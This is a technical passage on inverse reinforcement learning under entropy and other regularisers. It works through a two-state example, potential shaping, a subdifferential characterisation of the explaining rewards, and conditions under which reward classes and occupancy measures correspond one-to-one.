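Take the reward of 0 in state 1 and $2\log3$ in state 2, for either action, with Shannon entropy at $\tau=1$. Both states offer the same two destinations, so the two Bellman equations share a log-sum-exp:

$$V_1=\log\big(e^{V_1/2}+e^{V_2/2}\big),\qquad V_2=2\log3+\log\big(e^{V_1/2}+e^{V_2/2}\big).$$

Hence $V_2=V_1+2\log3$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $V_1=\tfrac12V_1+\log(1+3)$, so $V_1=2\log4=\log16$ and $V_2=\log16+\log9=\log144$. The rest follows by arithmetic.

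| State | $V^*$ | $q^*$ (stay) | $q^*$ (move) | Probability of staying | Probability of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 16 | log 4 | log 12 | 4/16 = 1/4 | 12/16 = 3/4 |
| 2 | log 144 | log 108 | log 36 | 108/144 = 3/4 | 36/144 = 1/4 |

This is the observed policy, with the occupancy measure worked out earlier. The optimal return is $f^*(r)=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12\log16+\tfrac12\log144\big)=\tfrac12\log48\approx1.936$. As a check, the agent spends $\tfrac58$ of its time in state 2 and so collects a reward of $\tfrac58\cdot2\log3\approx1.373$. Subtracting its penalty of $-0.562$ adds the rest.

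Starting from $V=0$, the first sweep gives about 0.693 and 2.890, and the second about 1.733 and 3.930. The errors halve with each sweep after that. Both values rise by the same amount, 1.040, between the two sweeps, so the bounds in the stopping rule coincide and give the exact value of $f^*(r)$, about 1.936. The policy is correct after one sweep because it depends only on the difference between the two values. This early convergence is due to the symmetry of the example. In general, the bounds close gradually.

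Replacing $2\log3$ by an arbitrary reward $\rho$ for steps that begin in state 2 makes the gradient visible. The same calculation gives

$$f^*(r)=\frac{\rho}{4}+\log\big(1+e^{\rho/2}\big),$$

whose derivative in $\rho$ is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\rho/2}}$. At $\rho=2\log3$ this equals $\tfrac14+\tfrac38=\tfrac58$, the fraction of time that the agent spends in state 2.

The weaker the penalty, the closer the agent comes to pure reward maximisation. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* studies this effect in general. In the example, the odds of heading for state 2 are $3^{1/\tau}$ to 1. A pure maximiser would always head there and collect a reward of about 1.648. The regularised agent falls short of that by 0.275 at $\tau=1$, by 0.110 at $\tau=\tfrac12$ and by 0.013 at $\tau=\tfrac14$.

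The optimal behaviour also depends on the type of penalty. Suppose an agent has two actions whose values differ by $d$, and the penalty is $h(p)=\tfrac12\sum_a p(a)^2$, which differs from a Tsallis entropy only by a constant. The agent picks the better action with probability $\tfrac12(1+d)$ when $d<1$, and with probability 1 when $d\ge1$. Here $d=\log3\approx1.099$, so the agent heads for state 2 every time, whereas the same reward produced 3-to-1 odds under Shannon entropy.

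### How shaping changes the optimal return

Shaping leaves the optimal behaviour alone but changes how much that behaviour earns. Adding $u=(E-\gamma P)\eta$ to the reward adds $(1-\gamma)\nu_0\cdot\eta$ to the return of every occupancy measure, so

$$f^*(r+u)=f^*(r)+(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0\cdot\eta,\qquad \nabla f^*(r+u)=\nabla f^*(r).$$

The Bellman equation shows the same result in each state. The new values are $V^*+\eta$, and every action value in state $s$ changes by the same amount, $\eta(s)$. The policy depends only on the differences between these action values, so it stays the same.

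The other reward from the example pays $\log3$ for each step toward state 2. Its values are $\log16$ in both states, and its optimal return is $\log4\approx1.386$. The potential that turns it into the state-based reward is 0 in state 1 and $2\log3$ in state 2. This adds $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2\log3\approx0.549$ to the return, bringing it to 1.936.

The optimal return $f^*(r)$ can therefore differ between rewards in the same class, although its gradient is the same for all of them. Ranking by $f^*$ is uninformative for rewards that explain the same behaviour, because adding a suitable constant to any of them gives it any desired optimal return. The suboptimality $f(\mu)+f^*(r)-r\cdot\mu$ is the same for every reward in a class, because the shift appears in both $f^*(r)$ and $r\cdot\mu$ and cancels. An agent that flips a fair coin in both states earns about 1.792 under the state-based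 reward and 1.242 under the other, but its suboptimality is 0.144 in either case.

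## Finding all the rewards that explain a behaviour

By the Fenchel–Young equality, the rewards that explain $\mu$ are exactly the elements of the subdifferential $\partial f(\mu)$. Written out, membership means

$$\bar h(\mu')-\bar h(\mu)\ \ge\ r\cdot(\mu'-\mu)\quad\text{for every }\mu'\in\mathcal M.$$

A reward explains $\mu$ exactly when no change of behaviour would increase the reward earned by more than it increases the penalty. This condition fully solves the inverse problem, but it is awkward to use because it compares $\mu$ with every other occupancy measure. Handling the penalty and the constraints separately gives a formula that one can evaluate.

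### Separating the penalty from the constraints

The function $f$ is the sum of $\bar h$ and the indicator $\delta_{\mathcal M}$. Suppose $g$ is a subgradient of $\bar h$ at $\mu$ and $n$ is in the normal cone of $\mathcal M$ at $\mu$. Adding the inequalities that define $g$ and $n$ shows that $g+n$ is a subgradient of $f$ at $\mu$, so every such sum is a reward that explains the behaviour.

The converse can fail. One example on the real line is the sum of $-\sqrt x$, set to $+\infty$ for negative $x$, and the indicator of the set $x\le0$. This sum is finite only at $x=0$, so every number is a subgradient of it there. But $-\sqrt x$ is infinitely steep at zero and has no subgradient there, so the sum of its subdifferential and the normal cone is empty. The converse fails here because the two domains share only an endpoint.

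The Moreau–Rockafellar theorem excludes such cases when the relative interiors of the two domains share a point. The relative interior of a convex set consists of the points from which one can move a little in any direction within the smallest flat space containing the set, without leaving the set. For a line segment, that is everything except the two ends. If one function is polyhedral, meaning that the region above its graph has finitely many flat faces, its domain only has to contain a point from the relative interior of the other domain.

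Here $\delta_{\mathcal M}$ is polyhedral, and $\bar h$ is finite on the non-negative vectors, whose interior is the set of strictly positive vectors. So the theorem applies if some occupancy measure is positive everywhere, which again only requires that the agent can reach every state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call their version of this requirement Slater's condition, and they state it as a non-empty relative interior of the feasible set. Every non-empty convex set in a finite-dimensional space has one, so the condition as written excludes nothing. Their proofs rely on more than that, namely a strictly positive occupancy measure. A footnote in the same paper asks for a feasible point in the relative interior of the penalty's domain, which for a penalty on the policy amounts to the same thing, and this is the version to check. When it holds,

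$$\partial f(\mu)=\partial\bar h(\mu)+N_{\mathcal M}(\mu),$$

where $N_{\mathcal M}(\mu)$ is the normal cone and the sum of two sets contains every sum of an element of one and an element of the other.

### The normal cone is the shaping subspace

Suppose $\mu$ is positive everywhere, and let $d$ be any vector with $(E-\gamma P)^{\top}d=0$. For small enough $\varepsilon>0$, both $\mu+\varepsilon d$ and $\mu-\varepsilon d$ satisfy the flow equations and have no negative entries, so both belong to $\mathcal M$. Any vector $n$ in the normal cone must therefore satisfy both $n\cdot d\le0$ and $n\cdot d\ge0$, so $n$ is perpendicular to every such $d$. By a standard fact of linear algebra, the vectors with this property are exactly those of the form $(E-\gamma P)\eta$, so the normal cone is the space $U$ of potential shaping.

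The cone is larger if the agent never takes some action, because lowering that action's reward gives the agent no reason to start taking it.

Without a penalty, the explaining rewards are the normal cone alone. For an agent that uses every action in every state, as in the running example, that is $U$, whatever the agent's probabilities are. A differentiable penalty changes the set to

$$\partial f(\mu)=\nabla\bar h(\mu)+U.$$

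The set has the same shape and direction as before, but it is shifted away from the origin by an amount that depends on the behaviour. Two agents with different probabilities can now be explained by different rewards. If the penalty strength $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the shift does too, and the set returns to $U$.

### The gradient of the penalty

To find the shift, write $\pi_s$ for the action distribution in state $s$ and $\nu(s)$ for the total frequency of that state, so that $\bar h(\mu)=\sum_s\nu(s)\,h(\pi_s)$. Raising $\mu(s,a)$ slightly has two effects. The agent spends more time in $s$, and pays $h(\pi_s)$ for it. Its policy in $s$ also tilts toward $a$. By the quotient rule,

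$$\frac{\partial\pi(b\mid s)}{\partial\mu(s,a)}=\frac{\mathbb 1\{a=b\}-\pi(b\mid s)}{\nu(s)},$$

where $\mathbb 1\{a=b\}$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. The tilt is smaller in a state with a large total, but the penalty in that state counts for proportionally more, and the two factors of $\nu(s)$ cancel. What remains is the formula that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive:

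$$\nabla\bar h(\mu)(s,a)=h(\pi_s)+\nabla h(\pi_s)(a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,\nabla h(\pi_s)(b).$$

The right-hand side involves only the policy. An analyst who knows the action probabilities in each state can therefore write down one reward that explains the behaviour without knowing how often the agent visits each state or the transition law, which enters only through $U$.

Adding the same constant to every entry of $\nabla h$ leaves the formula unchanged. Since $h$ matters only on probability distributions, we can extend it to other vectors in different ways, but the resulting gradients differ only by such a constant, so the choice doesn't affect the formula. The formula also holds when the penalty varies from state to state.

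For Shannon entropy, $\nabla h(p)(a)=\tau(\log p(a)+1)$. The ones cancel, and so do $h(\pi_s)$ and the average of $\tau\log\pi$, which leaves

$$\nabla\bar h(\mu)(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Relative entropy from a reference policy $\pi_0$ works in the same way and gives the reward $\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$. If the agent follows the reference policy, this reward is zero for every state and action. The reference policy must give every action a positive probability.

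The third penalty comes from the Tsallis family. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked with the member of index $\tfrac12$, which is common in research on bandit problems (repeated choices with no change of state). It is $h(p)=2\tau\big(1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)}\big)$, with gradient $-\tau/\sqrt{p(a)}$. Substituting this into the general formula gives

$$\nabla\bar h(\mu)(s,a)=\tau\Big(2-\sum_b\sqrt{\pi(b\mid s)}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s)}}\Big).$$

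We can check this against the known optimal policy for the same penalty, $\pi(a\mid s)=\tau^2/(x_s-q(s,a))^2$, where $x_s$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the action value gives $q(s,a)=x_s-\tau/\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s)}$, which depends on the action in the same way.

The table shows the results of applying the three formulas to the running example with $\tau=1$. The agent heads for state 2 with probability $\tfrac34$ from either state, compared with $\tfrac35$ under the reference policy for relative entropy.

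| Penalty | Reward for heading to state 2 | Reward for heading to state 1 | Difference | Equivalent reward per step from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | −0.288 | −1.386 | 1.099 | 2.197 |
| Relative entropy | 0.223 | −0.470 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Tsallis-1/2 entropy | −0.521 | −1.366 | 0.845 | 1.691 |

The last column gives the reward that explains the agent's behaviour if the agent receives it for every step that begins in state 2 and receives nothing in state 1. This reward is again twice the difference because of the discounting.

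The same 3-to-1 odds therefore support different conclusions about how much the agent values state 2. Shannon entropy requires a larger difference than Tsallis-1/2 entropy here, but the order reverses for rare actions. If an agent with two actions takes one of them once in a hundred times, that action must be worse by 4.60 under Shannon entropy and by 8.99 under Tsallis-1/2, because $1/\sqrt p$ grows much faster than $\log(1/p)$ as $p$ approaches 0.

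The same argument covers penalties on the occupancy measure itself. For the joint entropy of states and actions, the gradient is $\tau(\log\mu(s,a)+1)$, and the rewards that explain the behaviour are $\tau\log\mu+U$. In the example, the reward for each step from state 2 then has to be $\log15\approx2.708$. The joint penalty discourages the agent from spending most of its time in one state, so a larger reward is needed to produce the same odds.

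### The one-to-one correspondence

The forward map and the inverse map now fit together. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the result as a one-to-one correspondence between reward classes and occupancy measures. It rests on these assumptions:

- The state and action sets are finite, the discount factor is strictly between 0 and 1, and the analyst knows it, the transition law, the starting distribution and the penalty.
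- The agent behaves optimally for some reward minus that penalty, and any function of state and action may serve as the reward.
- The penalty $h$ is continuous and strictly convex on the action distributions.
- The penalty is steep: it is differentiable wherever every action has positive probability, and its gradient grows without bound as any probability goes to zero.
- Every policy visits every state with at least some fixed positive frequency.

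Under these assumptions, the map from a reward class to its optimal occupancy measure, and its inverse, are

$$r+U\ \longmapsto\ \nabla f^*(r),\qquad\qquad \mu\ \longmapsto\ \nabla\bar h(\mu)+U,$$

and together they pair every reward class with exactly one point in the relative interior of $\mathcal M$, and every such point with exactly one class. Given the last assumption, the relative interior consists of the occupancy measures with every entry positive.

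The proof combines earlier results. Strict convexity gives each reward a single optimum, and shaping does not change it, so $\nabla f^*$ assigns one occupancy measure to each class. Steepness keeps that optimum off the boundary, as the next paragraph explains. Conversely, if $\mu$ is any occupancy measure with all entries positive, the reward $\nabla\bar h(\mu)$ explains it. Every reward that explains $\mu$ lies in the class $\nabla\bar h(\mu)+U$, so $\nabla f^*$ maps exactly one class to $\mu$.

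Shannon entropy is an example of a steep regulariser. Suppose an agent always takes the same action in some state, and an alternative is worse by an amount $C$, counting everything that follows. If the agent gives the alternative a small probability $\varepsilon$, it loses $C\varepsilon$ in expected reward on that visit, but its penalty falls by at least $\tau\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which exceeds $C\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ is below $e^{-C/\tau}$. The agent therefore does better by trying the alternative occasionally, however bad it is. Tsallis-1/2 entropy is also steep, and so is relative entropy if the reference policy gives every action positive probability.

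Under a steep penalty, the two maps run between reward classes and the relative interior of $\mathcal M$, since every optimum lies there by a corollary in the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. The 2024 appendix gives the range as the whole of $\mathcal M$, which is slightly too large. For example, a deterministic policy has an occupancy measure in $\mathcal M$ with zero entries, and no finite reward explains it under such a penalty.

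For Shannon and relative entropy, a weaker assumption about visits is also enough, namely that the agent can reach every state. The same paper shows that if some occupancy measure is positive everywhere, an agent can miss a state only by giving some action zero probability, which these penalties prevent. The assumption of a fixed minimum visit frequency matters more for bounding the error.

The correspondence maps the interior of a bounded polytope onto an unbounded space of reward classes. With one state and two actions, it is the logit, which maps the probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the real numbers. Very large rewards correspond to behaviours very close to the polytope's boundary.

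### Every explaining reward contains its own value function

Cao and colleagues had proved the Shannon case in 2021 by a different route, through the Bellman equation. Their theorem is the one behind the earlier count of $|S|$ degrees of freedom, and it gives the reward explicitly. For a policy with all probabilities positive and any choice of optimal values $v(s)$, the only possible reward is

$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

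The first term is $\nabla\bar h(\mu)$, and the other two are the shaping term with potential $v$. So the theorem describes the set $\nabla\bar h(\mu)+U$. It also shows that the potential equals the agent's value function, which the subdifferential alone does not show.

To verify the theorem, we substitute $V=v$ into the regularised Bellman equation, which gives the action values $q_v(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Their log-sum-exp is $v(s)+\tau\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to one. The equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the optimal value function, and the softmax of these action values is $\pi$. Conversely, an optimal policy under this penalty satisfies $\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)=q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, so the policy and the values uniquely determine the reward.

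Cao and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality (which compares the exponential of an average with the average of exponentials) at the states where the difference between the true value function and $v$ is smallest and largest. This shows, without using the contraction property, that the smallest difference is at least zero and the largest is at most zero.

The same structure holds for every penalty covered by the correspondence. Averaged over the agent's own actions, $\nabla\bar h(\mu)$ equals $h(\pi_s)$ in each state, because the last two terms of the gradient formula cancel. An agent with this reward therefore earns exactly enough in each state to pay its penalty. Its net return is zero from everywhere, and since its behaviour is optimal, its optimal value function is zero. Adding the shaping term of a potential $\eta$ raises the optimal values by $\eta$. Hence every explaining reward is

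$$r=\nabla\bar h(\mu)+(E-\gamma P)V^*,$$

where $V^*$ is the value function that belongs to $r$ itself.

This makes $\nabla\bar h(\mu)$ unusual in its class. An agent with this reward values every state equally, so it has no reason to plan ahead, and neither the transition law nor the discount factor affects its choices. It follows the policy $\pi$ in any environment with the same states and actions. An analyst who used $\tau\log\pi$ to predict an agent's behaviour after a change in the dynamics would therefore always predict the same policy.

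Cao and colleagues connect this with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of algorithms. Some of these assume that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. For an optimal regularised agent, this amounts to assuming that $\pi(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$, as if the value function were constant. They conclude that many methods implicitly assume that the demonstrator is myopic. The reward these methods find can still be a valid explanation, because the theorem permits any value function, but the choice of that reward over other valid ones comes from the assumption rather than the data.

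The theorem also shows that, under the entropy penalty, potential shaping is the only way to change the reward without changing the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that when the dynamics are fixed, other changes can also preserve an unregularised agent's policy. For example, if the agent strictly prefers one action, it keeps its policy when the reward for another action falls a little, and this change is usually not a shaping term. Under the entropy penalty, the same change would alter the action probabilities.

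A finite number of steps $T$ makes little difference as long as the reward may vary with time. The policy and the values then carry a time index, and Cao and colleagues obtain

$$r_t(s,a)=\tau\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+v_t(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s').$$

A known terminal reward fixes $v_T$. The values at all earlier times remain free.

### Recovering the state reward

In the running example, with Shannon entropy and $\tau=1$, one reward that explains the behaviour is $\log\pi$, the logarithm of the observed probabilities. The forward calculation used a reward of $2\log3$ for every step from state 2 and gave the values $\log16$ and $\log144$. With these values as potentials, the shaping term should turn $\log\pi$ back into that reward.

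| State | Action | log π | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | log(1/4) | ½ log 16 = log 4 | 0 |
| 1 | Move | log(3/4) | log 16 − ½ log 144 = log(4/3) | 0 |
| 2 | Stay | log(3/4) | ½ log 144 = log 12 | log 9 |
| 2 | Move | log(1/4) | log 144 − ½ log 16 = log 36 | log 9 |

Since $\log9=2\log3$, it does. But the potentials had to come from the forward calculation, because the policy determines only the column of logarithms. Any other pair of potentials would give a reward that explains the agent equally well. For example, using $\log16$ for both states adds $\log4$ to every entry and gives $\log3$ for each step toward state 2, which is the other reward from the earlier sections.

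The link between potentials and values also provides a test that needs no optimisation. Given a candidate reward and an observed policy, compute the regularised return $V^\pi(s)$ that the policy earns from each state, which takes one linear system. If the reward explains the policy, $V^\pi$ is its optimal value function, so

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)$$

must equal $\nabla\bar h(\mu)(s,a)$ for every state and action. Conversely, if the two agree everywhere, the reward differs from the gradient by a shaping term and does explain the policy.

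A reward of $\log3$ for moving out of state 1 and nothing otherwise does not explain the observed policy, though it seems plausible for an agent that favours state 2. Under this reward, the observed policy would earn about 2.155 from state 1 and 1.331 from state 2. For staying in state 1, the expression above is then $\tfrac12\cdot2.155-2.155\approx-1.077$, not the required $\log\tfrac14\approx-1.386$. Solving the forward problem shows that an agent with this reward would leave state 2 with probability 0.58, in order to collect the bonus for moving out of state 1 again.

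### Rewards that depend on the next state

Some authors let the reward also depend on the next state, as $\bar r(s,a,s')$. The agent's expected return depends only on the average of $\bar r(s,a,s')$ over the next state, so such a reward explains a behaviour exactly when its average does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the full set of explaining rewards as all sums of a reward $r(s,a)$ from $\nabla\bar h(\mu)+U$ and a function of $(s,a,s')$ whose average over the next state is zero.

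The paper miscounts this extra freedom. The averaging takes $|S|^2|A|$ numbers to $|S||A|$ numbers and can produce any result, so the functions that average to zero form a space of dimension $|S||A|(|S|-1)$, not $|S|(|S||A|-1)$ as the paper states. In the example, each of the four state-action pairs leads to one next state with certainty, so the reward for arriving at the other state never matters. This gives four free numbers, which matches the first expression and not the second, which would give six.

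### The economists' version

Econometricians had inverted choice probabilities long before this, in the random-shock models described earlier. If $\varepsilon_a$ is the shock to action $a$, the expected payoff of the best action is

$$W(q)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_a\big(q(a)+\varepsilon_a\big)\Big].$$

$W$ is convex because it is an average of maxima of affine functions. If $q(a)$ rises by a small amount, the maximum rises by the same amount when $a$ is the chosen action and otherwise does not change. So the derivative of $W$ with respect to $q(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$, provided that ties have probability zero. $W$ therefore has the same role as $h^*$, the conjugate of the penalty in one state, and its gradient is again the policy.

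V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proved in 1993, in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, that one can invert this map: the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the action values. For Gumbel shocks of unit scale the inversion is

$$q(s,a)-q(s,b)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s).$$

The equation is useful in practice because an analyst can estimate its right-hand side by counting, whereas John Rust's nested fixed-point method (1987) solves the agent's whole decision problem again for each candidate reward. Kang lists both among the field's classical methods.

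The inversion recovers action values rather than rewards. With Gumbel shocks of mean zero, the differences above give $q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$, where $V(s)$ is unknown in each state. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from $q(s,a)$ gives Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward, with the same $|S|$ unknowns.

A calculation in Kang's note shows that, with these shocks, the average shock of an action when the agent chooses it is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In the example, the agent takes the less attractive action only when its shock is favourable, and the shock then averages $\log4\approx1.386$. For the more attractive action, the average is $\log\tfrac43\approx0.288$. A reward of $\log\pi$ cancels these averages, so every state is worth zero.

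Khai Chiong, Alfred Galichon and Matthew Shum present the full conjugate duality in *Duality in Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016). They allow a general distribution of shocks and show that the action values consistent with observed probabilities $p$ are the subgradients of the conjugate $W^*$ at $p$. They compute these subgradients by solving an optimal transport problem, which assigns a fraction $p(a)$ of the shocks to each action $a$ so as to maximise the total payoff from the shocks.

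The transport problem also gives the penalty implied by a model that has random shocks but no explicit penalty. $W^*(p)$ is minus the largest average shock that an agent can collect while choosing its actions with frequencies $p$. The agent in the example collects $\tfrac34\log\tfrac43+\tfrac14\log4\approx0.562$ per step, so its entropy penalty is $-0.562$. Other shock distributions give other penalties. If the shocks are bounded, the agent never takes an action whose value is far enough below another's, and its choice probabilities then do not determine the size of the gap.

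## Checking whether the correspondence is one-to-one

The one-to-one pairing of reward classes with occupancy measures depends on several assumptions, and real problems often violate at least one. An agent may have to obey a safety rule, or it may never try some action or enter some part of its world. In most of these cases, the rewards that explain the behaviour form a set larger than one reward class, but in one case no such reward exists. The table lists the checks in the order an analyst can make them.

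| Check | How to test it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is strictly convex | Look for a straight piece in $h$ | One reward has many optimal behaviours |
| The penalty has no kink at the observed behaviour | Differentiate $h$ at the observed probabilities | One behaviour has several reward classes |
| The penalty is steep | See whether the slope of $h$ diverges as a probability goes to zero | A behaviour that omits some action is optimal for a whole cone of rewards |
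| No safety constraint is active | Compare each safety cost with its limit | The cone of active constraint costs joins the explaining rewards |
| The agent visits every state | Look for states whose total frequency is zero | Rewards in those states are free, or have only an upper bound |
| Under a steep penalty, the agent uses every action | Look for zeros in the policy | No finite reward explains the behaviour |

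### Flat pieces and kinks

One state and two actions are enough to show how the shape of the penalty matters. Let $x$ be the probability of the second action and $y$ the gap, meaning the second action's reward minus the first's. Suppose the agent has a habit of choosing the second action three times in four, and pays $f(x)=\tfrac12|x-\tfrac34|$ for departing from it. This penalty fails the first three checks at once:

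- A gap of exactly $\tfrac12$ just covers the cost of choosing the second action more often, so every $x$ from $\tfrac34$ to 1 is optimal.
- A gap anywhere from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ is too small to be worth breaking the habit for, so all of these gaps explain $x=\tfrac34$.
- Every gap of $\tfrac12$ or more explains $x=1$.

If we plot all pairs $(x,y)$ in which the gap $y$ explains the behaviour $x$, we get a staircase. A horizontal step is one reward with many behaviours, and a vertical step is one behaviour with many rewards. By the Fenchel–Young equality, the same plot with its axes exchanged belongs to the conjugate, so every horizontal step of $f$ is a vertical step of $f^*$ and the other way round. Here

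$$f^*(y)=\begin{cases}-\tfrac38 & y\le-\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac34y & -\tfrac12\le y\le\tfrac12\\[2pt] y-\tfrac18 & y\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The two straight pieces of $f$ became the corners of $f^*$ at $\pm\tfrac12$. The kink of $f$ at $\tfrac34$ became the middle piece of $f^*$, whose slope is $\tfrac34$, and the two endpoints of $f$ became the outer pieces.

A closed proper convex function $f$ is *essentially smooth* if its domain has a nonempty interior, $f$ is differentiable there, and its gradient's norm tends to infinity towards the boundary. It is *essentially strictly convex* if it is strictly convex on every convex set of points at which it has a subgradient. Rockafellar proved that such a function has one of these properties exactly when its conjugate $f^*$ has the other. If $f$ has both, $\nabla f$ maps the interior of the domain of $f$ one-to-one onto the interior of the domain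 of $f^*$, and its inverse is $\nabla f^*$.

The theorem does not apply directly to $f=\bar h+\delta_{\mathcal M}$, because $\mathcal M$ lies in a lower-dimensional slice and has no interior in the full space. We therefore treat $f$ as a function on that slice and $f^*$ as a function of the reward class. (Along the shaping directions, $f^*$ is affine.) Since $\mathcal M$ is bounded, $f^*$ is finite everywhere, so it is essentially smooth exactly when it is differentiable, which corresponds to the first check. The second and third checks together make $f$ essentially smooth on the slice. Then $f^*$ is strictly convex across reward classes, so no two classes share a gradient.

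Adding Shannon entropy to the habit penalty makes it strictly convex and steep, which repairs two of the three failures, but the kink remains. The gaps that explain $x=\tfrac34$ now run from $\log3-\tfrac12\approx0.599$ to $\log3+\tfrac12\approx1.599$. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has this penalty in both states, with a habit of heading for state 2 three times in four. Any reward between 1.20 and 3.20 for each step that begins in state 2 then explains its behaviour. With entropy alone, only $2\log3\approx2.197$ did.

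A kink in the penalty leaves the reward class undetermined only for behaviour at the kink. If the same agent headed for state 2 with probability 0.8, the penalty would be differentiable there, and the agent's behaviour would again determine a single reward class.

### The general formula

A theorem in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper covers kinks, unused actions and safety constraints together. A safety constraint is a cost $\psi_i(s,a)$ whose discounted average must not exceed a limit, $\psi_i\cdot\mu\le b_i$. It is active if the agent is exactly at the limit. Write $e_{s,a}$ for the reward that is 1 for the pair $(s,a)$ and 0 for every other pair. Then $\mu$ is optimal for $r$, among the occupancy measures that satisfy the constraints, exactly when

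$$r=g+u+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\xi_i\,\psi_i-\sum_{\mu(s,a)=0}\zeta(s,a)\,e_{s,a}$$

for some $g\in\partial\bar h(\mu)$, some shaping term $u\in U$, and some numbers $\xi_i\ge0$ and $\zeta(s,a)\ge0$.

The terms after $g$ make up the normal cone of the feasible set at $\mu$. To show that they lie in the cone, we multiply them by $\mu'-\mu$ for any other feasible $\mu'$. The shaping term gives zero. Each active cost gives $\xi_i(\psi_i\cdot\mu'-b_i)$, which is at most zero because $\mu'$ satisfies the limit. Each unused pair gives $-\zeta(s,a)\mu'(s,a)$, which is at most zero because frequencies aren't negative. The sum is therefore at most zero, as the definition of the normal cone requires. The cone contains nothing else by Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities.

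The paper illustrates the theorem with a single state and the reward $(0,2)$, so the true gap is 2. The table shows what an analyst would recover from the optimal behaviour in each setting. The last row has no penalty.

| Setting | Optimal behaviour | Gaps that explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy, $\tau=1$ | (0.12, 0.88) | exactly 2 |
| Half the squared 2-norm, $\tfrac12\sum_a p(a)^2$ | (0, 1) | 1 or more |
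| Shannon entropy, second action capped at 3/4 | (1/4, 3/4) | $\log3\approx1.099$ or more |
| No penalty | (0, 1) | 0 or more |

Under plain Shannon entropy, the second action has probability $e^2/(1+e^2)\approx0.881$, and its log-odds equal the gap of 2. In all the other settings, the behaviour gives only a lower bound on the gap.

### Actions the agent never takes

Under half the squared norm, as an earlier example showed, the agent drops the worse action once the gap reaches 1. The slope of this penalty is $2x-1$, which is only 1 at $x=1$. In the notation of the theorem the gradient at $(0,1)$ is $(0,1)$, and the true reward decomposes as

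$$(0,2)=(0,1)+1\cdot(1,1)-1\cdot(1,0).$$

The middle term is a constant, which is a shaping term. The last term has $\zeta=1$, which is how much worse the first action is than the behaviour requires. Every $\zeta\ge0$ gives the same behaviour. The bound also scales with the penalty, since a penalty of strength $\tau$ requires a gap of at least $\tau$. The full squared norm corresponds to $\tau=2$, so the true gap of 2 would exactly equal the threshold.

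This penalty is the standard example of a sparse regulariser, meaning that its optimal policies can give some actions zero probability. With more than two actions, the agent subtracts a threshold from all the action values in a state and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold is chosen so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. Action values of 1, 0.6 and 0 give a threshold of 0.3 and a policy of $(0.7,\,0.3,\,0)$. An analyst who sees only this policy can infer that the first action is worth exactly 0.4 more than the second, because differences in value equal differences in probability for the actions in use. The analyst can infer only that the third action is worth at least 0.3 less than the second.

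Steep penalties rule this out, and steepness is easy to check for the family that Jeon and colleagues studied, $h(p)=-\lambda\sum_a p(a)\phi(p(a))$. The slope of each term at zero is $-\lambda\phi(0)$, so the penalty is steep if $\phi(p)$ grows without bound as $p$ goes to 0, and not if $\phi(0)$ is finite. Tsallis penalties are therefore steep for indices up to and including 1, which is Shannon entropy. Half the squared norm has index 2, so it is not steep, and the same is true of every other index above 1.

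In their abstract, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe identifiability up to potential shaping as a consequence of entropy regularisation, which may fail under other regularisers. More precisely, their formula implies that a penalty that isn't steep loses the one-to-one pairing only for behaviours that leave out some action. If the gap is $\tfrac12$ instead of 2, the agent with the squared-norm penalty chooses the second action with probability $\tfrac34$, and the slope at $\tfrac34$ recovers the gap of exactly $\tfrac12$. So an analyst who has seen the agent take every action in every state can use a sparse regulariser and keep the one-to-one pairing. A steep penalty guarantees the pairing before anyone has seen the behaviour.

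The zeros in $\mu$ also show how large the explaining set is. Each unused pair adds one independent direction to the $|S|$ directions of shaping, provided that the agent visits every state, no safety constraint is active, and $h$ is smooth. In the two-state example, an agent that always heads for state 2 leaves two pairs unused, so its explaining rewards have dimension $2+2=4$. This is the dimension of the whole reward space, so the behaviour imposes only inequalities on the reward.

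### Safety constraints

In the capped example, an agent with Shannon entropy and a gap of 2 would choose the second action with probability 0.88 if it were uncapped, but the cap limits this probability to $\tfrac34$. Its behaviour therefore matches that of an uncapped agent with a gap of $\log3$. An analyst who knows about the cap can conclude only that the gap is at least $\log3$. An analyst who doesn't will infer that the gap is exactly $\log3$, wrongly ruling out the true reward.

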